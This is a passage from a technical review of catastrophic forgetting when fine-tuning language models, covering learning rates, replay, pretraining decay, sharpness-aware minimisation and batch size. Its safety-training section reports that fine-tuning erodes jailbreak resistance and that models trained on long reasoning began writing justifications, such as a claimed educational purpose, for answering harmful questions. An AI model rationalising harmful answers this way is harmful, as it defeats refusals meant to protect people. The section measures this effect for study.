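Lowering the rate further eventually stops reducing forgetting, as Marek and colleagues found in their experiments. At low rates, the weights follow almost the same continuous path whatever the rate, and a smaller rate only divides this path into more steps. Likewise, for the parabola, reducing the rate from 0.15 to 0.01 lowers the factor from 4 to 1.05, but a further reduction to 0.001 lowers the factor only to 1.005.

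A theoretical bound in Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, has a similar shape. It applies to a model that must improve by a fixed amount $\Delta$ on the new data. If $\lambda$ is the size of each step, measured by how far it changes the model's predicted probabilities, the rise in the old loss is at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With invented values of 0.1 for $k_1\Delta$ and 1 for $k_2\Delta^2$, cutting $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.15. Another tenfold cut lowers it only to 0.105. Because this is an upper limit, the actual forgetting may be smaller.

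Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on two specialised tasks, calculating medical scores from patient notes and judging how well products matched shopping queries. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ preserved much more ability in mathematics, programming and instruction following than higher rates did, usually with similar accuracy on the specialised task. They point out that many studies reporting severe forgetting used $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$. In some of their runs, however, the low rate gave noticeably lower accuracy on the specialised task than higher rates did, and in some it did not fully prevent forgetting.

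The safe rate also depends on the training text. On the shopping task, models could train either on the label alone or on a written explanation followed by the label. With labels alone, $5\times10^{-6}$ worked about as well as $10^{-6}$. Lin and colleagues attribute this to explanations containing more hard tokens, which are tokens the model considers improbable. In their theory, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it.

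### When a low rate learns too little

Some tasks consist mainly of hard tokens. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, fine-tuned models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could have known the answers beforehand. They compared ordinary fine-tuning at the learning rate at which the model learned the new task best with fine-tuning at a small fixed rate, the largest that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation tests. The table gives accuracy on the new facts in per cent, then the average change on four general tests in percentage points.

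| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Small fixed rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| Loss-adaptive rate (FINCH) | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

The small rate prevented most of the forgetting but also about half of the learning. More training might have recovered some of that learning, since lower rates need more steps and every run stopped after at most five epochs. The small rate reduced learning less when Llama-3-8B was trained on instructions in Galician, a language with little training text. Judges rated the small-rate model at least as good as the original in 94 per cent of comparisons, counting ties in part, against 97 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

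FINCH, the method of Prashant and colleagues, changes the learning rate during training according to the current loss. Its derivation starts from a single SGD step. The step can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the learning rate and the length of the gradient. For the usual language-model loss, the length of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the loss. If $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss on the current batch, the increase in the old loss is therefore at most

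$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal L_i}+C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\mathcal L_i$$

At a constant rate, this limit is highest at the beginning, when the model finds the new text most surprising. FINCH keeps it steady by setting

$$\eta_i=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal L_i}}$$

with a constant $\kappa$ that users tune. When the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises from $\kappa/2$ to $2\kappa$, a fourfold increase. The practical version uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at $5\times10^{-5}$. Standard schedules do the reverse for most of training, since they reach their highest rate soon after the start and then decrease it.

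The low starting rate fits what Rofin and colleagues found, that most feature drift happens early. FINCH also did well on the other tasks. Over three tasks and two models, its average changes on general tests added up to a loss of 3.9 points, compared with 61.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. But Prashant and colleagues tried six learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning and chose the run by its accuracy on the new task alone. An intermediate rate may have retained much more with slightly lower accuracy, so FINCH's advantage over a well-chosen fixed rate is probably smaller than these totals suggest.

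Stopping training too soon can make a low learning rate look bad in another way. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one epoch the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, and it had improved only a little in other subjects. Transfer was even poorer with a smaller learning rate. After eight epochs, instruction following had risen above its starting level, from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent.

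A very aggressive schedule, with a constant rate of $10^{-4}$ (twice the standard rate) for 16 epochs, eventually reduced performance broadly, including in mathematics. For this kind of data, the best rate was high enough to get past the early dip without causing damage later. These runs started from a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so they provide less evidence about the loss of abilities from earlier instruction training.

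### Off-policy data or too high a rate?

A different explanation for forgetting is the source of the training text. Ordinary fine-tuning is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers that people or other models wrote. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so the training text changes as the model does. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. found that on-policy methods learned new tasks with much less forgetting, and argued that training on the model's own answers is a key reason.

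Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of these comparisons with other learning rates and batch sizes. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolUse, a task that involves choosing software tools and filling in their inputs. Both settings below use ordinary fine-tuning, and all values are accuracies in per cent.

| Setting | ToolUse | General average | Instruction following | Programming | General knowledge |
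|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Rate $5\times10^{-5}$, batch 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |
| Rate $10^{-5}$, batch 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on ToolUse, but its general average was 9.27 points higher. The ToolUse test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. Anyone who chose the setting by ToolUse accuracy would have picked the harsher one and concluded that fine-tuning causes severe forgetting.

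The damage was also very uneven, with general knowledge, which the test measures with multiple-choice questions, hardly changing while instruction following fell sharply. Joshi and colleagues found this pattern across three tasks. At their highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Rofin and colleagues used six tests, all multiple-choice, so their results may understate the effect of a high learning rate on a model's writing. Some of the lost performance may come from a change in how the model tends to answer. Prashant and colleagues report that after ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's answers on an instruction-following test shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572.

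Joshi and colleagues also tested this correction on two tasks in sequence, training the model first on chemistry questions and then on ToolUse. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in both stages, the model forgot most of the chemistry it had learned. When they lowered the rate to $10^{-5}$ and the batch size from 32 to 16 for the ToolUse stage only, the model learned both tasks and retained its chemistry about as well as with an on-policy method.

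They also repeated four experiments by Chen and colleagues that compared fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's own answers to each question. The gentler settings use smaller batches and a learning rate five or ten times lower. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on five other abilities, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Aggressive fine-tuning | Gentler fine-tuning | GRPO |
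|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, the model trained with the gentler setting learned more than the one trained with the aggressive setting and forgot nothing on average, though both used the same off-policy data. Training on off-policy data therefore does not always cause severe forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still found that fine-tuning lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. The aggressive run in the first row had almost exactly the same loss, and changing the settings removed it.

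Some results in the table still support the on-policy view. With the smaller model, GRPO retained more than the gentler fine-tuning on both tasks and also learned more general knowledge. Joshi and colleagues say that GRPO remains stronger there. These pairs also don't isolate the learning rate, because the batch size changed too. Their wider search gives better evidence about the rate. They tried seven rates, chose the best batch size for each, and found that forgetting increased with the rate under both ordinary fine-tuning and an on-policy alternative.

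### Tuning for gain and retention together

That alternative was self-distillation, a method from Shenfeld and colleagues. The model being trained, the student, generates an answer to a question. A second copy, the teacher, is also given a correct example answer and predicts each next token of the student's answer. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. This keeps training on-policy while still using a fixed set of example answers.

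For a fair comparison, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings of both methods with the same rule. If $\Delta_L$ is the gain in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ the change in average accuracy on earlier abilities, which is usually negative, the rule picks the run with the highest

$$U=\Delta_L+\Delta_R$$

A run that gains 30 points and forgets 2 has a score of 28, and so beats one that gains 32 and forgets 8. They used nine kinds of earlier ability and trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, ToolUse and questions from the US bar exam. The results, in percentage points, were:

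| New task | Method | Gain | Forgetting | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| ToolUse | Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| ToolUse | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

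The methods performed almost equally well on chemistry and ToolUse, but on the bar exam self-distillation learned more and forgot about half as much. The model lost 19 points in mathematics with ordinary fine-tuning and 2 with self-distillation. The difference was even clearer when forgetting was limited to at most 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning could then gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while self-distillation could gain 18.5.

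Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. This helps people who cannot test many settings, although training takes about 1.9 times as much computation. Self-distillation still forgot more when the run was chosen by new-task accuracy alone, which on the bar exam added 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of forgetting. Choosing the ordinary fine-tuning run the same way on chemistry added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of forgetting.

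The rule gives one point on the new task the same weight as one point on the average of nine earlier abilities, so a one-point gain on the new task offsets a nine-point loss in a single ability. The bar-exam run selected this way for ordinary fine-tuning had lost about 23 points in instruction following. Someone who relies on a particular ability would do better to set a limit on forgetting and choose the run with the largest gain on the new task within that limit. Joshi and colleagues also test this version.

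Testing every combination of seven learning rates and three batch sizes takes 21 runs. Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter search that starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate. If the model forgets more than 2 points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. The search halves the remaining range each time, so it takes three runs to choose a rate. A fourth run tries the best rate with a larger batch, and the search stops if the combined score does not improve. When they applied the search to their existing results, it found the best setting for chemistry and ToolUse in four runs. On the bar exam, it ended 2.7 points below the best combined score.

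They could also replace the nine kinds of test with three, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. They chose these three using the chemistry task, then found that using only these three on the other two tasks led to the same settings as using all nine.

Spotting a damaging run without testing any old abilities would take even less work. Joshi and colleagues tested whether the loss on the new task, or any of several measures of how far the weights had moved, could serve as a warning sign. None differed noticeably between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide, which fits Peng and colleagues' evidence that the direction of the move matters too. The mean principal angle might be a better warning sign, since it measures the change in the model's activations and needs only the base model and some text.

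In these experiments, training longer at a low learning rate did not fully match training at a higher one. A third epoch on the chemistry questions slightly increased the gain with little extra forgetting, but the best two-epoch runs at higher rates still learned more. This is consistent with the result of Marek and colleagues, who let each run take as many steps as it needed. The third epoch added only 50% more steps, which cannot make up for a rate several times lower.

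### What happens to safety training

Many models have learned to refuse harmful requests before users fine-tune them, and fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour as it can any other. Joshi and colleagues used nine kinds of test, two of which measure this behaviour. One tests the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals, and the other tests how it handles openly harmful requests. The values below are accuracies in per cent for the Qwen2.5-7B runs that the combined rule selected.

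| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Handling of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry, ordinary fine-tuning | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| ToolUse, ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| ToolUse, self-distillation | 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam, ordinary fine-tuning | 10.7 | 65.2 |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | 11.8 | 70.9 |

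Careful tuning limited the loss of jailbreak resistance but did not prevent it. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average, but jailbreak resistance, which was already low, fell by about a sixth. On-policy training gave no consistent protection, and on chemistry it more than doubled the loss of resistance. An average over many abilities can hide a decline in safety, so anyone who wants to preserve refusals should test them separately.

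The training data also matters. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning weakened their models' safety even as other abilities improved. The models began to produce reasoning that justified answering harmful questions, for example by claiming that the answer had an educational purpose. Training on the same problems without the long reasoning weakened safety much less. Since the optimiser settings were the same in both cases, a lower learning rate alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

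### Replay makes high rates usable

Marek and colleagues avoid the extra steps that a low rate needs by using replay. They add a second term to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $L_{\text{replay}}$ measures performance on text like that of the earlier training and $\lambda$ here sets how much it counts. In the English-to-Spanish experiment, models with replay could train at a high rate and reach the target loss in Spanish much sooner, with little loss of English. For the fastest version, they simply mixed old and new text in the same batch. Without replay, the same high rates caused severe forgetting. A lower rate still reduced forgetting somewhat when they used replay, but far less depended on it.

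The original training text is often unavailable, but a pretrained language model can generate text that resembles it. Using text generated this way before fine-tuning worked about as well as using the real data. It worked even for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training. Given only the start-of-sequence marker, the model wrote passages resembling scientific articles, stories and computer code.

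The way replay text is used can affect how much a model forgets. One experiment fine-tuned the Llama model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with replay text from a different model's training data. Ordinary training on the replay text made forgetting worse, possibly because the model had to learn yet another kind of text. Penalising changes to the model's predicted probabilities for that text almost eliminated forgetting. This penalty pushes the model to keep its old predictions, whether or not they match the text.

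Replay also helped at low learning rates. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which they chose to limit forgetting. The model still lost some of its earlier knowledge with ordinary fine-tuning, and replay prevented most of this loss.

Neither a low learning rate nor replay can prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per weight. It was too small to predict both English and Spanish well, so any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A model of the same size with far less pretraining still had spare capacity, and with replay it improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 50 million weights, and only the Verilog test used a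 model with a billion or more.

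## The learning rate of the earlier training stage

The learning rate in the earlier stage has the opposite effect on forgetting to the fine-tuning rate. Models tend to forget less during fine-tuning if they were pretrained at a high rate, and more if the rate fell close to zero at the end of pretraining. Most language models finish pretraining with such a fall, called decay, because it lowers the pretraining loss.

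### The edge of stability

The one-weight parabola gave a ceiling of $2/\eta$ on the curvature at which training can settle, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at a rate of 0.01. This ceiling matters because training can end near it. Rofin and colleagues describe a pattern, reported by Cohen and colleagues in 2021, in which sharpness gradually rises during gradient descent until it reaches the ceiling and then oscillates around it. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the oscillating state the edge of stability.

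Suppose a network trains at a learning rate of 0.1 and its sharpness has risen to 19. In the most sharply curved direction, each step multiplies the weights' distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −0.9, so they cross to the other side and land 10 per cent closer to the bottom. At a sharpness of 21 the factor is −1.1, and each step leaves them 10 per cent farther away. Because the curvature of a network's loss varies from place to place, these growing jumps move the weights out of the sharply curved region into a flatter one.

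If the learning rate is cut to 0.01, each step at a sharpness of 21 multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.79. The weights then move smoothly towards the minimum, and sharpness can keep rising until it reaches 200. If a later task moves the weights by 0.1, the quadratic bound limits the rise in the old loss to ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1 at a sharpness of 20, and to 1 at a sharpness of 200. Cutting the rate only raises the limit on sharpness, so a model that stops training soon afterwards may never get near 200.

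The same effect could work against Stable SGD, which lowers the learning rate from task to task, so later tasks may end in sharper minima.

It is uncertain whether language models follow this pattern. They are trained on random batches, usually in a single pass over the text, with adaptive optimisers, and Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that the pattern holds under these conditions. The optimiser alone makes $2/\eta$ an unreliable limit on sharpness. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, $2/\eta$ is about 6,700. But Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with gradients of around 0.001 has an effective rate of 0.3, which would put its limit near 6.7. Any limit therefore applies to a rescaled curvature, and $2/\eta$ can at best predict whether sharpness rises or falls.

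### Longer pretraining can increase forgetting

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on a set of assistant dialogues, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

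They named this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in models with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more text and trained at lower rates. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and ended every run at a rate of zero. When they fine-tuned these models at a fixed rate, the increase in pretraining loss still grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. It also grew when they added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them.

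At first, extra pretraining improved the models faster than it made them fragile. Later the fragility grew faster than the improvement, so the loss after fine-tuning fell and then rose again. This turning point came earlier at higher fine-tuning learning rates.

The final learning rate was the same in every run, so it cannot explain these results, but learning rate decay could still have contributed. The runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, and each spent a little under a fifth of its steps below a tenth of the peak rate. The longest run therefore had 32 times as many steps at these low rates as the shortest, which gave sharpness much more time to rise towards the ceiling that decay had raised.

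A lower fine-tuning learning rate can compensate for a more fragile model, but only if the model still learns the new task at that rate. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best new-task performance, longer pretraining eventually led to a higher pretraining loss after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and to worse new-task performance on two of the six.

Their theory explains the fragility without relying on the learning rate. It uses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. A feature the network hasn't learned by the end of pretraining stays at zero during fine-tuning. Suppose the old task needs a feature at strength 1 and the new task needs it at strength 3. If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, its absence adds 1² = 1 to the old-task loss, both before and after fine-tuning. With longer pretraining, the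 network learns the feature and this error disappears, but fine-tuning then moves the strength to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4. The extra pretraining therefore raises the final old-task loss by 3.

### Forgetting jumps when the rate falls

Rofin and colleagues attribute catastrophic overtraining to learning rate decay. Their best evidence comes from models trained with a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which raises the rate over a short initial period, holds it constant for most of pretraining and lowers it only at the end. This schedule separates the effects of training on more text from those of lowering the rate.

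Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, takes too much computation to measure in models with billions of weights, so the researchers estimated it by adding very small random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions for pretraining text changed. On a model with 14 million weights, where they could compute both, the estimate closely followed the true value. In SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate fell.

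They then fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3 for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting suddenly increased at the point where the decay had begun. Feature drift, measured by the mean principal angle, was constant up to that point and then rose sharply. If the amount of text alone caused overtraining, both should also have grown during the long stable phase.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Another change at the same point in pretraining, such as a different mix of text, would produce the same timing. The comparison also does not control for how much each checkpoint learned during fine-tuning. All the checkpoints had the same number of fine-tuning steps, but the sharper ones may have learned more in them.

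Their direct test did not show the expected effect. They resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Estimated sharpness changed in nearly the same way in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the test was too short, at about 4 billion tokens, or that switching to a different training dataset interfered with it. Either explanation is plausible, but the causal claim has no support from their own interventions.

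### Models with the same pretraining loss

Marek and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their English-to-Spanish experiment, where they also varied the pretraining learning rate. Models pretrained at higher rates had forgotten less English by the time they reached the target loss in Spanish, with or without replay.

The models in this comparison started with equal performance on the old task and finished with equal performance on the new one. The comparison tests the level of the pretraining learning rate, not its decay. Each run stopped at a fixed loss, so Marek and colleagues could not know its length in advance and did not use their usual decay schedule. The main weakness is that the models are hundreds of times smaller than SmolLM3.

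### Higher rates and shorter decay

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (May 2026) tests changes to pretraining on a larger scale, with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights and trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. Each was fine-tuned at many learning rates on code, mathematics, instructions or text about music, and the paper plots the trade-off between the new-task loss and the pretraining loss.

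The main learning-rate experiments pretrained the 60-million-weight model on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on code. The trade-off improved as the peak pretraining rate increased, up to the highest rate tested, $3\times10^{-3}$, which was ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

These plots show the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, not how much it rose during fine-tuning. A model that starts with a higher loss could forget less and still finish with a higher loss. The models with high peak rates started with a higher loss than those with lower peak rates, but finished with a lower one.

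Shortening the learning-rate decay had a similar benefit. With a warmup–stable–decay schedule, decaying over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5 per cent, the shortest decay tested, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning.

The paper also checks whether these gains come from lower curvature. It measures curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, which avoids the main weakness of the largest eigenvalue. A higher peak learning rate lowered this curvature at every step of the comparison.

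### Training directly for flat minima

The learning rate affects sharpness only indirectly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims at flatness explicitly. At each step it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta_t+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

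The paper uses $\rho=0.05$. When a weight is almost at the bottom of a parabola, the ordinary gradient is close to zero whatever the curvature. SAM instead uses the gradient at a point 0.05 away, which is about 1 if the curvature is 20 and about 10 if it is 200. It therefore keeps pushing the weights in a steep valley but lets them settle in a flat one.

For the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM pretraining, compared at the same loss on the new task. SAM's benefit was smallest for instruction data, perhaps because that data was the most similar to the pretraining text. The benefit also grew with the amount of pretraining, which fits the idea that long pretraining with AdamW makes models increasingly sharp.

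SAM models still forgot less than AdamW models when the paper compared models with equal pretraining loss. This comparison tested whether SAM had only slowed down learning, so that its models resembled AdamW models from earlier in training. On three of the five datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. Using it only during the learning-rate decay, the last 10 per cent of training, kept much of the benefit and added about 10 per cent to the compute. This is consistent with the view that the decay phase causes much of the damage.

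The largest experiment took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower, 42.9 against 43.2 averaged over a set of general benchmarks. When the two versions were compared at the same loss on the new task, the SAM version forgot 31 per cent less on one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent less on another and 35 per cent less on instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting on the music dataset, where the smaller models had shown some of their largest gains.

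### Pretraining without decay

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights at a constant learning rate after warmup. They compared these with models trained on three schedules that lowered the rate to zero or to a tenth of its peak. They then fine-tuned every model on instructions, choosing the fine-tuning rate separately for each.

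Removing the decay raised the pretraining loss noticeably. In the 8-billion-weight model, the loss rose by 0.127, which means the model gave the correct next token about 12 per cent less probability on average (as a geometric mean). The table shows the increase in loss, followed by scores after fine-tuning. The average score covers instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge, and the last column shows general knowledge alone. Each pair gives the model without decay first, then the best model with decay.

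| Model and pretraining tokens | Rise in pretraining loss | Average score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 350 billion | 0.071 | 54.4 / 54.1 | 35.9 / 36.7 |
| 8 billion weights, 500 billion | 0.127 | 55.0 / 53.9 | 42.7 / 43.7 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion | 0.048 | 50.4 / 49.7 | 34.5 / 34.2 |

The models without decay had the highest average in all three comparisons, but only by about a point or less. In two of the three, a model with decay scored higher on knowledge. The constant rate produced flatter models. By the end of pretraining, the 1-billion-weight models with decay were two to three times as sharp, measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Across the seven schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71.

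These are scores after fine-tuning, and a higher score could come from better learning as easily as from less forgetting. Yano and colleagues came closer to measuring forgetting in a further experiment, where they continued training an 8-billion-weight model, pretrained at a constant learning rate, on a higher-quality mix of text. They kept the rate constant in one version and lowered it to zero in the other. The best fine-tuning rate was the same for both, so only the decay differed. All values are scores in per cent.

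| Test | No decay, before → after fine-tuning | Decay, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 52.8 → 54.7 | 53.9 → 34.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 49.7 → 36.4 | 50.6 → 32.6 |

The version with decay lost much more in mathematics and somewhat more in reading. The mathematics test gave the models fewer worked examples after fine-tuning than before, so the difference between the two versions is more informative than either change alone. But the version with decay also became better at following instructions, scoring 68.6 against 64.1, so the two versions did not learn the new task equally well. In the 1-billion-weight models, the same change to the schedule made little difference to either test.

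Decay can therefore be useful if a model will be used without fine-tuning, or if the later fine-tuning is gentle. Yano and colleagues recommend releasing a version trained without decay if others will fine-tune the model. With a warmup–stable–decay schedule, a developer could do this without extra training by releasing a checkpoint from just before the decay.

### Sharpness or a lack of spare capacity?

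Marek and colleagues explain overtraining differently. They argue that long pretraining fills a model's storage capacity, after which the model can learn something new only by overwriting something old. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which means a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes.

Several of their results fit this account. Among models with 6 million weights, those pretrained on more text forgot more. Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. With a strong penalty on changes to their old predictions, small models and models with very long pretraining failed to reach the target loss in Spanish even after 100 epochs. Sharpness does not readily explain this failure, since training a sharp model with spare capacity should eventually find weights that suit both languages.

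Springer and colleagues' results on model size are consistent with this. They found no overtraining in a model with 7 billion weights. Three trillion tokens is only about 430 tokens per weight for that model, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

A lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Marek and colleagues measured capacity only through model size and pretraining loss, and their learning rate experiment held both constant, yet the models pretrained at lower rates still forgot more. SAM also reduced forgetting in models of the same size and pretraining loss. SmolLM3's forgetting barely changed during a long stable phase, and the model became fragile only during the learning rate decay that followed.

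The noise experiments are harder to interpret. Random noise contains nothing for a model to store, so its growing effect seems to support the sharpness explanation. But a model that has packed more information into the same weights may need each weight to be more precise. A lack of capacity would then cause forgetting through sharpness, and the two explanations would partly overlap.

A better test would start several copies of a model from one checkpoint in the stable phase and continue training them on the same text, decaying the learning rate in some copies and keeping it constant in the others. The copies with decay would reach a lower pretraining loss, so the others would need more training to match it. All the copies would then learn the new task to the same loss. If sharpness is responsible, the copies with decay should forget more even though they have seen less text. If only capacity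 matters, all the copies should forget about the same amount. Repeating the test with replay and no limit on the number of steps would show whether the copies with decay still had room for the new task.

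## Batch size

Stable SGD combined small batches with dropout and a falling learning rate, and the gentler fine-tuning runs of Joshi and colleagues combined small batches with a lower learning rate. The batch size may have contributed much of the benefit, or none of it. Fewer experiments vary the batch size alone, and their results seem to conflict. They are hard to interpret partly because the batch size affects both the noise in each update and the number of updates in a fixed number of epochs.

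### Noise and the number of updates

The gradient of a single example differs from the average gradient over the whole dataset. For one weight, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these differences. Averaging over $B$ examples reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/B$, and plain SGD multiplies the gradient by $\eta$, so each update contains noise with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. Over $K$ updates, the noise adds up to

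$$K\,\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}=(K\eta)\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

The learning rate summed over $K$ steps, $K\eta$, determines how far a steady gradient would move the weights. When $K\eta$ is fixed, the noise depends on $\eta/B$, the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size.

A network that trains for two epochs on 10,000 examples makes 1,250 updates with batches of 16 and about 156 with batches of 128. At the same learning rate, the larger batch divides both the noise variance of each update and the number of updates by eight, so the accumulated noise variance falls by a factor of 64. The summed learning rate also falls by a factor of eight, so the network may learn less.

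Raising both the learning rate and the batch size eightfold restores both quantities. Plain SGD should then behave almost as before, as long as the steps stay well below the size at which training becomes unstable.

This rule is less reliable for Adam. Adam divides its update by $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$, which is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt B$ when noise dominates the gradient. This keeps the noisy part of the update at about the same size for every batch size, but the part along the average gradient grows with $\sqrt B$. At the same learning rate, a batch four times as large moves the weights about twice as far in that direction at each step.

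### Why small batches could help or hurt

Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that training with large batches tended to end in sharp minima, and Jastrzębski and colleagues then linked the width of the minima to the ratio $\eta/B$. The one-weight parabola helps explain why. Noise keeps pushing the weight away from the valley floor while the gradient pulls it back. With small steps, the loss settles on average about $\eta\sigma^2/(4B)$ above its minimum. Gradients of single examples usually vary more where the loss is steep, so $\sigma^2$ is larger in a sharp valley. The weight then sits higher up the sides and escapes more easily.

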